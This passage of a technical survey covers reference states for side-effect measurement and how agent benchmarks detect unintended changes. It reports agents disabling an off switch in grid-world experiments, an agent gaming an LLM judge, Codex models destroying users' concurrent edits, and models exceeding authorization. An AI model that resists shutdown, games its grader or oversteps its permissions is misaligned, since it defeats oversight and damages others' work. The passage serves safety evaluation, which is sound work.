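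| Test | Failure it exposes | Initial state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the task | interference | stops outside changes | stays idle | stays idle |
| Continue after success | undoing the result | may undo something new, keeps what was there at the start | may undo either | keeps both |
| Late, preventable harm | leaving delayed harm to happen | prevents it | prevents it | avoids starting it if rollouts are used, but does not prevent it later |
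| Off switch | resisting shutdown | results conflict | disables it with most measures that count only losses | leaves it alone if rollouts are used and gains count |
| Long run of small changes | build-up | total stays within one tolerance | total stays within one tolerance, unless gaps grow by themselves | total can reach one tolerance per step |

### The off-switch experiment

In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues ran an off-switch test in a grid world that Turner and colleagues had designed. The switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables it. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and not finish the task, so a test that scored only task completion would reward the unsafe agent.

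Krakovna and colleagues tried their eight versions of the deviation measures with two references. With the initial-state reference, the agent left the switch alone under all eight. With the inaction reference, it disabled the switch under the three versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that counted only losses.

This is probably because the inaction reference includes the shutdown, so staying on counts as a gain, and these three measures penalize only losses. Plain unreachability also penalizes only losses, yet an agent using it left the switch alone. That measure depends on whether the agent can still reach the reference state, and an agent that has disabled the switch probably cannot reach the state in which the switch stopped it.

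Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the initial-state reference protected the switch because disabling it is irreversible. An agent that disables the switch can no longer reach any state in which the switch works.

They had no result for the stepwise reference because their formula for inaction rollouts assumes a deterministic world, and their implementation of this environment was not deterministic. They referred readers to the experiments by Turner and colleagues, in which the agent with the stepwise reference left the switch alone if it both used rollouts and counted gains, and disabled it otherwise.

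The two teams disagree about the initial-state reference. Turner and colleagues' agent with this reference disabled the switch, which they attribute to delayed effects. They add that it left the switch alone only at penalty weights above 1, where their agents also did not finish ordinary tasks. Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.67 for the comparison, whereas Krakovna and colleagues reported results for the best of eight weights, which may explain part of the disagreement.

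How a shutdown works also matters. Krakovna and colleagues note that their results do not carry over to another test environment, where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of the episode ending. A designer should therefore test the kind of shutdown operators will use, whether that means ending a program or withdrawing its access.

### How agent benchmarks look for unintended changes

Software agents built on language models rarely have an explicit side-effect penalty. The program that scores them usually contains the reference state. If developers train an agent on that score, the choice of reference gives the agent the same incentives as a penalty would.

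AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark with simulated consumer apps, is an early model for these scoring programs. It accepts different ways of doing a task but checks the records for "collateral damage", meaning changes the task did not call for. Some other benchmarks checked less. According to *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), the customer-service benchmark τ-Bench compares the final database with the intended one but does not check whether the agent changed unrelated records.

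Agent-Diff checks for changes that the task did not call for. It gives agents 224 tasks in copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. It records every database table before and after the run, then lists every record that was added, deleted or changed. Each difference must match a change that the task calls for or involve only a field that the designers chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Otherwise, the agent fails the task.

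That combines an initial-state reference with a list of permitted changes, much like the list of authorized writes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. Each run has its own isolated copy of the services.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A simulated user talks to the agent, but only the agent can directly use the tools that change records. A run passes only if it passes every check, including checks for extra changes.

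*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) also compares databases before and after each run, but scores harm separately from incomplete work. On its 24 safety tasks, an agent that does nothing scores 0, one that finishes safely can score 1, and one that does irreversible harm can score as low as −1. Agents given full instructions and tool guides took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs, depending on the model and the software around it.

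All three benchmarks can use the initial-state reference because only the agent changes the records. This no longer holds once other people share the database.

### Worlds that change while the agent works

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that simulates a smartphone with twelve apps. Messages arrive, orders change and the clock keeps running while the agent composes its next action. Comparing the phone before and after the run would therefore mix these changes with the agent's own.

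Gaia2 therefore checks the agent's writes, the actions that change something, against a list of those the task requires. The agent may read as much as it likes, but its writes must match the list in kind and number, so an extra write fails the run even if its effect is gone by the end. Froger and colleagues point out that this can distinguish an agent that puts a calendar event in the right place the first time from one that puts it in the wrong place and then moves it.

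In effect, Gaia2 uses the stepwise inaction reference without a rollout. An agent that does nothing for one step writes nothing, so every write deviates from the reference, and the list determines which deviations are allowed. Incoming messages do not count against the agent. A delayed consequence does not count either, unless the checker can recognize the write that caused it.

The Gaia2 checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded runs. But when Froger and colleagues used it as a training reward, an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code. This led the language model judging the messages to pass meaningless answers. Froger and colleagues added a style check to stop this.

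*CoAgent* (2026) uses a different reference for two agents that work at the same time. It accepts a result only if running the agents one after the other, in one order or the other, would have produced the same result. The paper notes that the benchmarks it adapted were not designed for agents that compete for the same records. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordination between agents, calls for benchmarks that measure how well agents anticipate, detect and resolve such conflicts.

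| Benchmark | What it compares | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Diff | all records before and after | initial state plus permitted changes |
| Thinkingbox | final records and extra changes | initial state plus permitted changes |
| ClawsBench | databases before and after | initial state plus permitted changes |
| Gaia2 | each write by the agent | stepwise inaction, no rollout |
| CoAgent | the result of two agents working together | the result of either agent going first |

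Real coding agents have already shown something like interference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they found edits a user had made during the run. OpenAI does not attribute this behavior to a reference state. It trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

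### Forty edits by colleagues and three by the agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to change two customers' addresses in a database that the user's colleagues are also using. The agent works in the database for an hour and changes both addresses correctly, but also changes a third customer's address by mistake. During that hour, the colleagues edit 40 other records.

A before-and-after comparison shows 43 changed records. The user asked for two of the changes, colleagues made 40, and one is the agent's mistake. Agent-Diff's rule would fail this run, but it would also fail an agent that made no mistake, because the colleagues' 40 edits would still be unexplained. If developers trained an agent to reduce the number of unexplained changes, they would be rewarding it for undoing the colleagues' edits.

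Replaying the hour without the agent gives a better comparison. The designer restores the starting copy, applies the colleagues' 40 edits, and compares the result with the actual database. Only three records differ, and one of them is the mistake.

This replay assumes that the colleagues would have made the same 40 edits anyway. Suppose that five of those edits were reactions to the agent. Staff saw the new addresses and redirected five parcels, one of them to an address the agent had changed by mistake. The replay includes all five redirections in the reference, so it misses the misdirected parcel. If the designer instead simulates what the colleagues would have done without the agent, the reference contains only 35 of their edits. Eight records now differ from it, and two of those differences are harmful: the wrong address and the misdirected parcel.

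According to Liu and Li (2026) in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, replays of this kind require the designer to have the random seeds and snapshots of the environment as well as a record of the conversation. They add that hidden information, irreversible actions and outside services that have since changed can make the replay less accurate.

A log of who wrote what takes less work because it requires no simulation. It lists three writes by the agent, one of which the user did not ask for. The parcel's redirection is not among them, because a colleague made that change. The agent also needs its own account, since the log would otherwise attribute its mistake to the colleague whose account it used.

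The designer should take the log from the database, not from the messages the agent's tools return. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a case in MedAgentBench, a medical-records benchmark, in which the agent receives a message that its write succeeded although no record has changed. The scoring program uses that message as evidence.

### A script that keeps running

Suppose the agent also leaves a script running when it finishes. The script changes nothing during the hour, but it edits ten more records overnight, while nobody else is working. The table shows how many changed records each method reports.

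| Method | At the end of the hour | The next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | 43 | 53 |
| Replay with the colleagues' edits fixed | 3 | 13 |
| Replay with colleagues free to react | 8 | 18 |
| Log of the agent's writes | 3 | 13, or 3 if the script has another account |

None of the four methods shows the script's edits at the end of the hour, because the script hasn't made any yet. An inaction rollout can reveal them in advance. The designer copies the whole system, including files and scheduled jobs, because a copy of the database alone would leave out the script. The designer then runs the copy through a simulated night with the agent switched off.

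Combining two methods also helps. The next morning, 53 records have changed, but only 43 of them were changed from the agent's account or the colleagues' accounts. The other ten are evidence that the script changed records, even if it runs under an account that nobody thought to check.

Counting changed records can still miss a conflict over a single record. Suppose a warehouse has 10 units of a product. A colleague sells 2 while the agent adds a delivery of 5, so the count should end at 13 whichever goes first. If both read the old count of 10 and the agent saves last, it writes 15 and erases the sale. The log contains two authorized writes, and the before-and-after comparison lists one changed record, which the agent was supposed to change. *CoAgent*'s rule catches the mistake because neither order gives 15.

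### Running the tests in an office

A designer should test the checker with an agent that does nothing before testing the real agent. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database, runs the correct solution to get an answer for comparison, and never restores the agent's version. This did not affect the benchmark's own software, but a separate program that read the database afterwards found the correct solution there. That program therefore passed an agent on its database check even though the agent had written nothing to the database and had only said goodbye.

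For the test without a task, the designer can tell the agent to wait while simulated colleagues make their 40 edits. The agent should write nothing. Some of the edits should touch files it worked on earlier, because Codex models tended to handle those edits badly. Time also has to pass while the agent waits. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform behind Gaia2, contrasts its continuous clock with VendingBench, a simulated vending business where time moves only when the agent acts. In that kind of simulation, the designer has to supply an explicit waiting action.

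The test after success can keep the session open for another hour once the agent has changed the two addresses. At the end, both changes should still be there and any temporary files should be gone.

A scheduled job is a good way to test for effects that appear after the agent reports success. Suppose the task requires the agent to schedule a nightly import that will overwrite the colleagues' edits unless someone turns off one setting. The agent passes if it turns the setting off before the import runs at midnight. Checking the database when the agent reports success would miss a failure, because the import would not have run yet.

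For the off-switch test, an administrator can schedule the session to shut down before the work is done and give the agent enough access to cancel the shutdown. The agent should leave the schedule alone and report that the work is incomplete. In a related test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond what they were allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That test compares a model's actions with what it was authorized to do, so the result does not depend on a reference state.

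To test the agent over a long run, the designer can allow one small formatting change per session and let the agent work through 30 sessions. Comparing the final state with the snapshot taken before the first session shows the total change, and a log shows which changes the agent made.

Each test needs repeated runs. If an agent reverts a colleague's edit in 5% of runs, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and twenty independent runs still have about a 36% chance of missing it. The designer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Thinkingbox shows how much agents can vary between attempts. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of individual attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. Those failures include unfinished work as well as unwanted changes.
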